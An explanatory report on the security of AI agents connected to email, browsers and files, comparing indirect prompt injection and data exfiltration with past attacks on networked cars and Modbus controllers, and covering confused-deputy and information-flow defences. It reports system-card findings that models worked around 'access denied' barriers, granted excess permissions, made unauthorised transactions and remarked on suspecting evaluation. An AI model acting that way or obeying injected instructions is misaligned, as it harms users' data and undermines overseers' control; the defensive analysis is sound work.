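# Security of AI agents given tools, browsing and email access after safety evaluation

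## What a safety evaluation covers and what connection changes

A language model takes in text and produces text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, test each model before releasing it and publish the results in a long document called a system card. The same model is then used in settings the testers may never have seen, such as a web browser, a company's mailbox, a folder of contracts or a program that pays invoices. The security of AI agents is the study of what can go wrong in those settings, whether through an attack or an error, and how well the earlier tests predict it.

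In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a chat model and tests it by typing to it. The testers ask for help with fraud and malware, try to talk the model out of its refusals, and are satisfied with the results. A software company then builds an office assistant on the model. An accountant at a small firm signs up and connects the assistant to her mailbox, a browser and the firm's store of client files. The model's weights are the same as when it passed the tests, but it now has access to her email, the web and the client files, and it can receive text from anyone who emails her or publishes a web page it visits.

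### One request, step by step

The typing sessions were a *safety evaluation*, a set of tests of a model's behaviour or capabilities under stated conditions that someone uses to decide on its release or use. These sessions tested the model only with a person at a keyboard. *Connection* means giving a model tools, web access or account access that its safety evaluation did not include. The software company and the accountant did this between them.

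Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and file any invoices. The model cannot open a mailbox itself. It runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The harness combines the software company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the accountant's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model's output contains a *tool call*, a structured request such as "fetch the ten newest messages", which the harness carries out. The harness then adds the messages to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until the model outputs an answer instead of another tool call. An *agent* is a language model run in software that lets it take actions as well as write text.

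Adding messages to the model's working text creates a security problem, because anyone who has the accountant's address can now put words into that text. The *attack surface*, all the points at which an outsider can supply input, used to be one text box. It now includes every incoming email, every web page the assistant opens and every document a client uploads. When an email enters the model's working text, it crosses a *trust boundary*, the line between a less trusted party (whoever wrote the email) and a more trusted one (the assistant, which acts with the accountant's permissions).

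The *threat model* also has to change. A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. Car makers had to rewrite theirs when they connected vehicles to mobile networks. The testers had in mind a user who wants forbidden help. In the accountant's office, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a stranger who wants a client's tax return. The stranger might send an email telling the assistant to forward the return. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content the agent reads. If the assistant complies, the result is *exfiltration*, the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it.

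*Least privilege* is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. An agent that files invoices needs permission to read mail and write to one folder, but not to send mail or search every client's records. People who build agents break this rule, and so do agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model sometimes gave automations broader permissions than an engineering task required.

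Researchers score attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on which unit is counted. If one malicious email in a hundred works and each email is an independent try, a stranger who sends a hundred succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same assistant then scores 1% per attempt and 63% per targeted mailbox. Real attempts are not independent. Sending a hundred copies of an email that failed may not improve the attacker's chances at all, while an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, may raise them above 63%.

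Companies also measure attack resistance differently. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (a user's own attempts to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget, so the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

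### Browsing and plugins in 2023

Chatbot tools became widely available in 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a launch post that the company has since marked as outdated, introduced a web browser, a code interpreter and plugins from outside firms such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI explained that a model by itself can only "emit text" and that another process has to act on the text.

Before the launch, OpenAI's red teamers, who test a product by attacking it, found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information sent to them. The company limited the browser to GET requests, which fetch a page and do not submit a form, and wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. One reason risks remained is that a page's address can itself carry information to whoever runs the server. The code interpreter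 had no internet access.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic description of it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks by someone else, and demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. One of their examples was an email assistant that can read mail, look up personal data and send mail. A hostile message could make the assistant leak the data with no human involved and pass the message on to the next mailbox, as a computer worm does.

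The two works disagree about the risks of a plugin that searches a user's own files, notes and emails, a question that still comes up. OpenAI, which offered the plugin, judged that it had no external effects, so the main risks were privacy and who was authorised to see what. Greshake and colleagues identify it as a route for attack, since a person who can get a document into the collection can get instructions into the text the model reads. OpenAI's reasoning holds only if the model has no other tools, because the plugin itself sends nothing anywhere.

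### Three changes

Connection does three separate things to the office assistant, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Connection lets strangers supply input to the agent. Some leave text on a web page it may open, while others send the text, usually by email, or trick the user into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues found that words on a page could influence Bing Chat even when a human reader could not see them. Refusal tests are a poor guide to how an agent handles such text, because they check whether the model produces forbidden content, such as malware. Whether "Send the March file to this address" is a legitimate request from the accountant or an attempted theft depends on who wrote it. The assistant therefore has to identify the author correctly, and a test in which every instruction comes from the user doesn't check this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests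 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI results that fit this reading. Attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often.

The model may also behave differently when it can act. A chat-only evaluation cannot test whether a model will work around an access restriction, because the model has no means of doing so. OpenAI tested this by placing models in simulated professional work just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the workarounds.

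Results for Claude Opus 5.5 support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates it broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 5, on the standard conversational tests. When writing code or operating a computer as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. These results are a reason to run both kinds of test, but they don't measure how tools affect a model, because the two sets of tests used different requests and Anthropic had switched off its production safeguards for the agent tests.

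Some models remark during safety tests that they suspect they are being evaluated. The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra. Such remarks do not prove that a model would treat a real mailbox differently from a simulated one, but they make a clean test record somewhat weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one.

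Lastly, a mistake now has effects outside the conversation. The accountant can delete a foolish email that a chat model drafts, but an assistant with email access may send it to a client. This can happen without an attacker. OpenAI tested for such mistakes in simulated workplace applications, using tasks made difficult by ambiguous instructions, look-alike resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe route to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user first, produced a harmful or unauthorised outcome at a rate of 18.8%, and Astra at 3.4%. For unauthorised transactions alone, the rates were 38.0% and 6.8%. These can exceed the overall rates only if OpenAI calculated them over fewer cases, presumably those in which a transaction was possible, which is another reason to ask for the unit. Because OpenAI designed the tasks to be hard, none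 of these rates estimates how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

### Who makes the connection

Sometimes the developer adds the tools itself, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it hosted a browser and code interpreter. A developer in that position knows every test it ran and every tool it is adding, but much less about what other people will build with the model.

The software company in the example is in nearly the opposite position. It knows its own tools well and knows the tests from the system card, which describes them in outline and gives scores. Some of those scores depend on a harness that the company does not have. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own site, claude.ai, where a standing prompt includes safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface that outside builders use. OpenAI's workplace tests allow a rough estimate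 of how much such instructions can matter. The company ran them again with its confirmation policy, a set of written instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval:

| Rate of misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
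| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For Sol, a page of instructions removed more than half of the bad outcomes. Astra depended less on the instructions, and they made no visible difference to its exfiltration results. OpenAI's users get these instructions by default. A company that writes its own harness may not have an equivalent, and if it builds on a model like Sol, leaving out such instructions could lead to many more bad outcomes.

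Some protections come with the model. OpenAI says it monitors all tool-using work in its external deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour. Other protections depend on whoever runs the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, separates safety training, which is part of the model, from product-level measures such as a sandbox (an enclosed environment for the agent's actions) and configurable network access. Because network access is configurable, somebody has to choose the setting and may choose badly.

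The accountant who clicks "allow" has probably not read a system card, and the permission screen shows her the mailbox but not the threat model. Vendors sometimes ask users like her to watch for suspicious behaviour. After Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, reviewed Anthropic's agent product Cowork, VentureBeat reported that he does not think it is fair to ask this of non-programmers.

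A tool's supplier also adds to the model's input, even before the tool is called. Under OpenAI's 2023 plugin design, the maker of each plugin wrote a description of it for the model, and ChatGPT included that description in the model's input whenever the user had enabled the plugin.

### What developers test now

The leading companies now test more than typed conversation, unlike the imaginary developer. OpenAI tested Astra in applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales, which covers a good part of the accountant's set-up. It graded the actions a model took as well as its final reply, and some of the test conversations had plugins connected. It also ran indirect injection attacks, both its own and those of an outside firm, Gray Swan, across coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests, one named "Connectors", because recent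 models scored too close to perfect for the tests to be useful for comparing them. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on adaptive attacks against coding, computer use and browser use, and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work.

The gap today is often between the tools the developer tested and the ones somebody attached later. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks with Astra, but it treats the result mainly as a signal about use inside the company, because outside use differs.

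Developers also add new connections later. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI had run the original tests and was making the new connection itself, and it could update its own card. The accountant's software supplier may add a payments tool to the assistant in the spring, with a two-sentence description by the tool's vendor. The developer's tests of email and browsing will still be informative about those functions, but nobody will have tested the payments tool unless the supplier did. Whether anyone has a duty to test it is a separate question.

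## What happened when cars and industrial controllers were put on networks

Makers of cars and industrial equipment have already faced a version of this problem. They designed machines to run unconnected, and they or their customers later attached them to phone networks, office networks and the internet. Researchers have since taken some of the machines apart and a regulator has counted the repairs, so there is a record of the failures and how long the fixes took.

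### Inside the car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control units, which run the engine, brakes, airbags, locks and radio. They exchange messages over shared cables known as Controller Area Network (CAN) buses, which the German supplier Bosch began developing in 1983. Some messages are for safety. For example, if the airbags go off, their control unit can signal the engine control unit to shut off the fuel pump.

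Foster and Koscher (2015) explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that each message on such a network carries a check value, so a receiving unit can tell if electrical noise has corrupted it. Nothing in the message lets the receiver verify who sent it. That was reasonable on a cable where the car's maker had chosen every device, but anyone who attaches a device, or takes over one already there, can imitate the others.

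In 2010 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Washington showed that someone with access to a car's internal network could apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to the car could also cut the brake lines. The researchers thought this was fair, and investigated whether they could do the same without touching the car.

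They could. In 2011 Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, reported tests on a mid-priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. Its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model in the car's year of manufacture. They tried four ways in:

| Channel | What the attacker needs | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| CD player | A driver who plays a doctored disc | A leftover update function, and a file reader that did not check the length of its input |
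| Dealers' diagnostic device | Access to the garage's Wi-Fi | The device accepted commands without authentication |
| Bluetooth | A compromised phone that the owner has already paired, or hours near the running car | Another missing length check, and a car that answered pairing requests the driver had not started |
| Cellular link | The car's phone number | A mismatch over message length, and a faulty authentication check |

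Every route gave the researchers complete control of the car. An attacker could reach the brakes even through the CD player, which is connected to a CAN bus, partly so that it can play warning chimes. The car had several buses, and a few control units passed messages between them. An attacker who controlled any unit on any bus could rewrite the software of these bridging units, because the manufacturer had designed them to accept updates over the bus. People in the industry told the researchers that manufacturers had often separated the buses for bandwidth and ease of integration, not for security as the researchers had once supposed.

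Checkoway and colleagues showed that distance no longer mattered by taking over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and making both chime with a single command. They also recorded conversation in the cabin and sent it out over the car's internet connection.

### Why the suppliers' tests missed it

Checkoway and colleagues give two explanations for the security flaws in cars. The first is that cars had not been on networks, so manufacturers had never needed to anticipate an outside adversary. The second is that different organisations wrote the software, and virtually all the flaws lay where one organisation's code met another's.

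The cellular link shows how this happens. One company supplied the software modem, which handled packets of up to 1,024 bytes. Someone else wrote the code connecting the modem to the rest of the unit, and apparently assumed that no message would exceed about 100 bytes. The researchers found no flaw in the modem, and the connecting code would have worked with any message the car's maker sent, since only an outsider would send a longer one.

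Car makers bought software much as they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and a contract for the finished component. Each supplier tested its own part against its specification. The manufacturer put the parts together, often without access to the source code, which made it hard to look for assumptions missing from the specifications. The manufacturer seems not to have known that the CD player contained the supplier's update function.

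The study covers a single model of car, and "virtually all" refers to a handful of flaws. It showed that skilled people could break in, but Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside research.

### The Jeep recall

Car makers continued to answer such research by saying that the attacks required physical access. When Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller demonstrated attacks on a Ford and a Toyota through the cars' internal networks, Toyota responded that the industry's focus was on preventing remote, wireless hacking, and that Toyota believed its own systems were secure.

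For *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) compared the internal layouts of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which combined many outside channels with a simple network and plenty of computer-controlled driving features. Its radio was connected to both CAN buses, so no separate bus protected the steering, although they needed further steps after taking over the radio before they could send messages to the rest of the car. New features had also widened what an attacker could do, since a car that parks itself has to accept steering commands over the network.

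In July 2015 security researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away while a reporter from *Wired* drove it on a highway (Fortune, 2015). The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), gives the order of events. On 16 July the company offered a software update, which owners could load from a USB drive or have a dealer install. On 22 July the mobile carrier closed the port that had let outsiders reach the radios. After that an attacker had to be within about 30 metres, and only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were still at risk.

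The carrier's change protected the whole fleet from long-range attack at once, but the software fix took two years to reach nearly all the vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, had been repaired by October 2015, even though the company was mailing USB drives to owners. The share reached 80% by July 2016 and 98.6% a year later, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), which left about 19,000 vehicles unrepaired.

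Fiat Chrysler never conceded that the cars were legally defective. It stressed that the attack had required expertise, a long time and physical access to one of the vehicles. These requirements offer limited reassurance, since an attacker can buy a Jeep, develop the attack on it and then use it on other people's Jeeps. When the regulator opened its own inquiry, described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file. Among other things, it wanted to find out whether the radio's supplier had sold similar units for other vehicles.

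### Modbus and the heating in Lviv

Factories, power networks and heating plants depend on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and motors. Many exchange data using Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A Modbus controller stores measurements and settings in numbered slots called registers. Another device can send a request to read or change a register, and the controller carries it out if it is well formed. Ordinary Modbus cannot check who sent the request.

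This was tolerable when the controllers sat on an isolated line. Johnson, Evangelopoulou and Pavlova explain in *Applying Lessons from Cyber Attacks on Ukrainian Infrastructures* that attackers then needed physical access to such systems. The simplicity of Modbus was also useful. One master device queried the others in turn and none could send a message unprompted, so engineers could work out the timing for a safety assessment. Later, managers wanted production figures in the office and engineers wanted to run distant sites from one control room. Operators installed switches and gateways that carried Modbus over ordinary computer networks, but the controllers still accepted requests as they had before.

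In January 2024 attackers sent Modbus commands from their own machines to the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O’Meara, 2024), a report by the security company Dragos, traces the intrusion to April 2023, when the attackers possibly exploited a flaw in an internet-facing router. They could reach the controllers because the company had not adequately separated the router from its management servers and heating controllers. The attackers also installed an older version of the controllers' software, which left the operators unable to monitor them. The controllers then reported false measurements, the system malfunctioned, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days.

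The scale of the attack and the malware used are both uncertain. Ukraine's security service told The Record that the attack affected more than 600 *households* and that the company restored service quickly, which would make it a much smaller event. Dragos itself made the assessment that the attackers used FrostyGoop, malware it discovered three months later. Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, and much of its advice is about monitoring.

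Modbus is known to accept commands without authentication, and FrostyGoop uses ordinary Modbus commands to read and write registers. Peterson objects in *And Still Awaiting Calls To Replace Unauthenticated Protocols* to calling FrostyGoop attack code, because it exploits no bug and Modbus was "working exactly as designed". He adds that most of the detection rules Dragos recommends match ones his company published in 2004. Graham and colleagues counted over 46,000 Modbus devices exposed to the internet in mid-2024.

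Security audits took place throughout this period. In 2016, *A Rising Tide*, by Bolshev, Larsen and colleagues, argued that many of them had produced a false sense of security because auditors assessed systems without considering the environment in which people used them. Auditors had become good at finding implementation bugs, such as a program that crashes on a malformed message. Automated tools can find these by sending broken messages until something fails. Design flaws are harder to find because the device is working as its designers intended, and the problem is who can now send it commands.

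One example is the electronic drive that sets a motor's speed. Rotating shafts vibrate dangerously at certain speeds, so engineers give the drive a list of speeds to avoid. Many drives let anyone on the network read and change that list without a password. In a test on one drive, Bolshev and colleagues made the motor and shaft shake severely. A tool that looks for flaws by sending malformed messages would have missed this problem, since every message in the test was valid.

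### The common sequence

Cars and industrial controllers became vulnerable through the same sequence of events. Isolation protected them at first, because an attacker had to be standing next to the machine. Nobody recorded that their security depended on this. People later connected them to networks for good reasons, such as sending automatic crash alerts or collecting production data, but did not replace the protection that isolation had provided. Remote attackers could then reach flaws that had done no harm for years.

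The evidence that engineers did not record isolation as a security requirement is indirect, and comes mostly from what they later built. If car makers had listed the separation of a car's data buses as a security requirement, somebody would have had to justify each unit that connected them. The industry's own account is that bandwidth often determined the layout. Johnson and colleagues likewise attribute the protection that industrial controllers got from isolation to how people installed them.

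Some of the flaws were also new. The Bluetooth and cellular faults in the 2011 car were in code added to support those connections. An attacker needed one of these faults to get in, and then reached the brakes through an older flaw, a CAN bus that did not check who sent each message. The Lviv attackers apparently got in through a router and then exploited the same weakness in Modbus. Fixing an entry fault stops that attack, but an attacker who finds another can still reach the same unprotected internal network.

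A failure to foresee the attacks doesn't fully explain what happened. Fiat Chrysler began building the first of the recalled vehicles in June 2012, the year after Checkoway and colleagues published. It had probably settled much of the electronics by then, so the timing doesn't prove neglect. The evidence of neglect is stronger for industrial controllers, because Peterson's detection rules were 20 years old when the heating failed in Lviv, and operators were still running Modbus without authentication.

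### Repairs, and why they were slow

Gateways pass selected traffic between an office network and the controllers. They can block traffic the controllers don't need, such as email, but they are also computers that need to be secured. In December 2015, attackers who cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine loaded malicious software onto the gateways. Even after the operators had restored their workstations, they could not send remote commands to the substations. Johnson and colleagues later examined a widely used industrial switch that a sponsor had lent them. Its administrator password was "Admin", which was also the default. The switch forces its owner to replace the default password during set-up, so they inferred that somebody had deliberately chosen it again.

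**Segmentation** divides a network so that a break-in at one point does not open the rest. Segmentation would have helped in Lviv. Checkoway and colleagues thought physical isolation would not work in cars, because the features people want depend on units exchanging messages. They suggested the more limited rule that a unit on two buses should accept new software only from the bus less exposed to outsiders. In industrial plants, someone has to argue that even a simple traffic limit is safe, because a limit that is too low could block a legitimate message to a safety system.

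The core problem with Modbus is its lack of authentication, and secure versions of the protocol exist. Johnson and colleagues found that few operators used them, partly because introducing one can trigger a new safety assessment of the whole application. Bolshev and colleagues point out that every program that uses a protocol has to change along with it, and that if devices still accept the old version to support older equipment, an attacker can use the old version too. Peterson accepts that replacement is slow in existing plants, but he criticizes the US government for not pushing for authenticated protocols in new plants, where the case against them is much weaker.

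Unused services were left in place, even though removing them should have been easy. Checkoway and colleagues found remote-login and file-transfer programs on car units that didn't need them, and used them in their attacks. The industrial switch still supported Telnet, an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted. Its owners could have turned such features off on recent models, but in many existing systems they had not.

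The same conflict slowed software patches. Once safety engineers have shown that a system works, they have good reason to leave it alone, since any change may introduce a fault and proving that it hasn't costs money. Security engineers expect to change the system whenever someone finds a flaw. Johnson and colleagues think that leaving a working system alone may be appropriate for safety assessment but is no longer sustainable for security. The quickest repair in either history avoided this conflict because the carrier closed the Jeep's port without changing anything inside the car.

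### How far the comparison holds for agents

The accountant's office assistant fits the sequence fairly well. While its developer was testing it by typing, only the user could give the model text, and that restriction protected the assistant whether or not anyone noticed. Connecting a mailbox removed that protection. The finding about boundaries between organisations also applies. One company supplies the model, another the harness and a third the payments tool, and each may test its own part and find nothing wrong. Permissions that are safe individually can also be dangerous together.

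Foster and Koscher describe an even closer parallel. Some insurers give drivers a device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port and records how they drive. Foster and other researchers found that they could attack one popular type by text message and reach the car's internal network. The car's maker had not installed the device and could not have tested it, so the driver who plugged it in was in much the same position as the accountant who clicks "allow".

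Agents should be easier to repair in some respects. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, as the carrier did when it blocked the port, whereas the carmaker had to mail 1.4 million USB drives. This doesn't help with models that people have downloaded, or with a harness that a customer wrote and no longer maintains. The leading developers also can't claim that they never had to think about attackers. OpenAI's testers, for example, were attacking plugins before the company released them in 2023.

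The comparison with AI agents fails on authentication. A Modbus controller accepts a short, fixed list of commands. If it could verify that a command came from the control room, most of the problem would be gone, because only the control room is entitled to give commands. Bolshev and colleagues warn that a secure protocol would still deliver a false reading if an attacker tampered with a sensor's signal before it entered the network. But a reading is only a number, so an engineer can check it against a second instrument or against what is physically possible.

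A language model has no fixed list of commands. Any sentence it reads may change what it does, and the wording can vary without limit. It also can't ignore strangers as a controller could, because an assistant that files invoices has to read mail from new suppliers. Software around the model can use the sender's identity to decide which actions to allow. But even if the accountant's assistant could be certain that an email came from a long-standing client, it would still have to work out which sentences were instructions and whether the client had the authority to give them. The client may have forwarded a letter that someone else wrote, or may be entitled to tell the firm what an invoice is for but not to order its payment.

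## Why harmless permissions become dangerous in combination

Each permission the accountant gave her assistant is reasonable by itself. The assistant has to read mail to find invoices, open client files to match them to a job, and send mail to query a wrong amount. But the permissions may not be safe together, a problem programmers ran into long before language models.

### The confused deputy

In the 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also made the compiler collect statistics in a file in the system directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave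 it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, found no faulty line of code. Banning writes to the system directory would have blocked legitimate uses, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The debugging code was correct when written, but it "became wrong" when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Connecting a tested model to a mailbox can likewise make behavior that was safe during testing unsafe.

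Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

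The assistant becomes a confused deputy when it uses the accountant's permissions to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Hardy's solution only partly applies to agents. His compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each piece the right authority. An agent has no such separation, because the model generates each tool call from the accountant's request and the stranger's email together.

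### The lethal trifecta

Tymshare's customer destroyed a file, but stealing one requires more. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an agent must have before a stranger can use it to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

One tool can give an agent more than one of these three things: private data, text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can write to it. GitHub's official connector for AI agents supplied all three, because it could read private code, read public issue reports, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. A web address can carry data, so data can leak through a tool that loads images from the web or through a link that the user clicks.

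Willison (2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws since April 2023, and describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case of the trifecta. Vendors fixed almost all of the listed flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they can't do this for a user who combines tools from several suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes such combinations easy.

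### One label for trust, one for secrecy

An ordinary permission check decides whether the assistant may use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this check with *information-flow control*, in which software attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases the two usual labels as the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

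*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies the labels to an agent. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Once the model reads an email from a stranger, everything it produces afterwards is untrusted, because nobody can say precisely which parts of its input affected the output.

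The secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. Data derived from two sources is open only to people on both lists. If the accountant and client A may read A's file, and the accountant and client B may read B's, then only the accountant may read a table comparing them:

{accountant, A} ∩ {accountant, B} = {accountant}

Two rules then cover most practical cases. An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending, deleting or paying, only if trusted data alone determined that action. It may send data out only through a channel where every reader is entitled to see that data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call these rules "trusted action" and "permitted flow" in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

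An injection breaks the trust rule, because untrusted text determines a consequential action. If a stranger's email makes the assistant send him a client's tax return, that also breaks the secrecy rule, because he isn't on the return's list of readers. Enforcing only the secrecy rule would prevent that theft, but the email could still make the assistant delete the return. Costa and colleagues therefore rely on the trust rule to stop injections and treat the secrecy rule as a limit on what an injection can achieve. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formalizes the link to Hardy's problem by defining what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and relating that definition to the trust label.

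The trust rule would make the assistant nearly useless if applied strictly, because after reading one supplier's email it could send nothing, not even a reply about the invoice. Designs such as CaMeL reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The theory also allows controlled exceptions. *Endorsement* lets someone treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and *declassification* permits a particular release of secret data. Whoever grants these exceptions may misjudge when they are safe.

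The guarantee has gaps even when the labels are right. Suppose the assistant opens one web page if a client owes tax and a different one if he doesn't. Whoever runs the pages can infer whether he owes tax, even though no figure has left the firm. Costa and colleagues do not prevent such indirect leaks, because that would in effect ban the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which may not be true of a payments tool whose vendor wrote the description.

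### Counting the paths

Possible leaks multiply quickly as an assistant gains permissions. Suppose the accountant's assistant takes in text from two outside sources (incoming email and web pages), can read three private stores (old mail, client files and the calendar), and can send data out in two ways (by sending an email or requesting a web address). Text from either source could direct the assistant to read any store and send out what it finds in either way, which gives a rough count of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible leak paths.

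| Set-up | Outside sources | Private stores | Ways out | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As connected | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Payments tool added | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Outgoing email removed | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| No way out | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The payments tool counts as a way out because a payment to an outsider can carry a message in its reference field. This one tool adds six paths. Removing every outside source or every private store would also bring the number of paths to zero, but the assistant could hardly do its job without them.

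The number of paths depends on what the person counting notices. If clients can upload documents to the file store, it is also a third source of outside text, and the original set-up has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths even without a payments tool.

The table covers only leaks. Deletion doesn't require a way out, and Tymshare lost its billing records without any data having to leave the company. If the assistant has permission to delete from all three stores, two outside sources create 2 × 3 = 6 paths to a deletion, and all six remain even if every way out is removed.

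### Why reviewing each tool misses this

A reviewer who checks the assistant's tools one at a time can approve all four in good faith, because no single tool gives an attacker a complete path for stealing data. The tool that reads mail can access outside text and private data but can't send anything out. The browser can read outside text and send data out but can't access private data. The file reader can access only private data, provided that only the firm's staff can add files, and the tool that sends mail can only send data out.

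Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with a very small example. Let cl(A) be everything an agent can eventually reach from a set of capabilities A. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂, and a forbidden result f requires both:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent can reach f alone, but the two can together. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another cannot show this, because each arrow means that the first capability is enough by itself to obtain the second. The leak in the accountant's office can need three ingredients, and if each comes from a different tool, even checking every pair of tools would not reveal the risk.

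Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades, but says his formal treatment of AI agents is new. He works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method. In his sample of 900 tool sequences from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. This shows that such dependencies are common in agents' work, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. His method also requires someone to list in advance which combinations produce which results, and the combinations nobody thought of are the most likely to cause trouble.

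The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of its capabilities. A "skill", or add-on package, with two capabilities allows four such sequences: either one alone, or both in either order. Reviewing two of these skills separately therefore covers eight sequences. An agent with both skills has four capabilities and 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences, 56 of which neither review covered. Most of them will be harmless or pointless. Every skill in a safe agent must be safe, but combining safe skills can still produce an unsafe agent.

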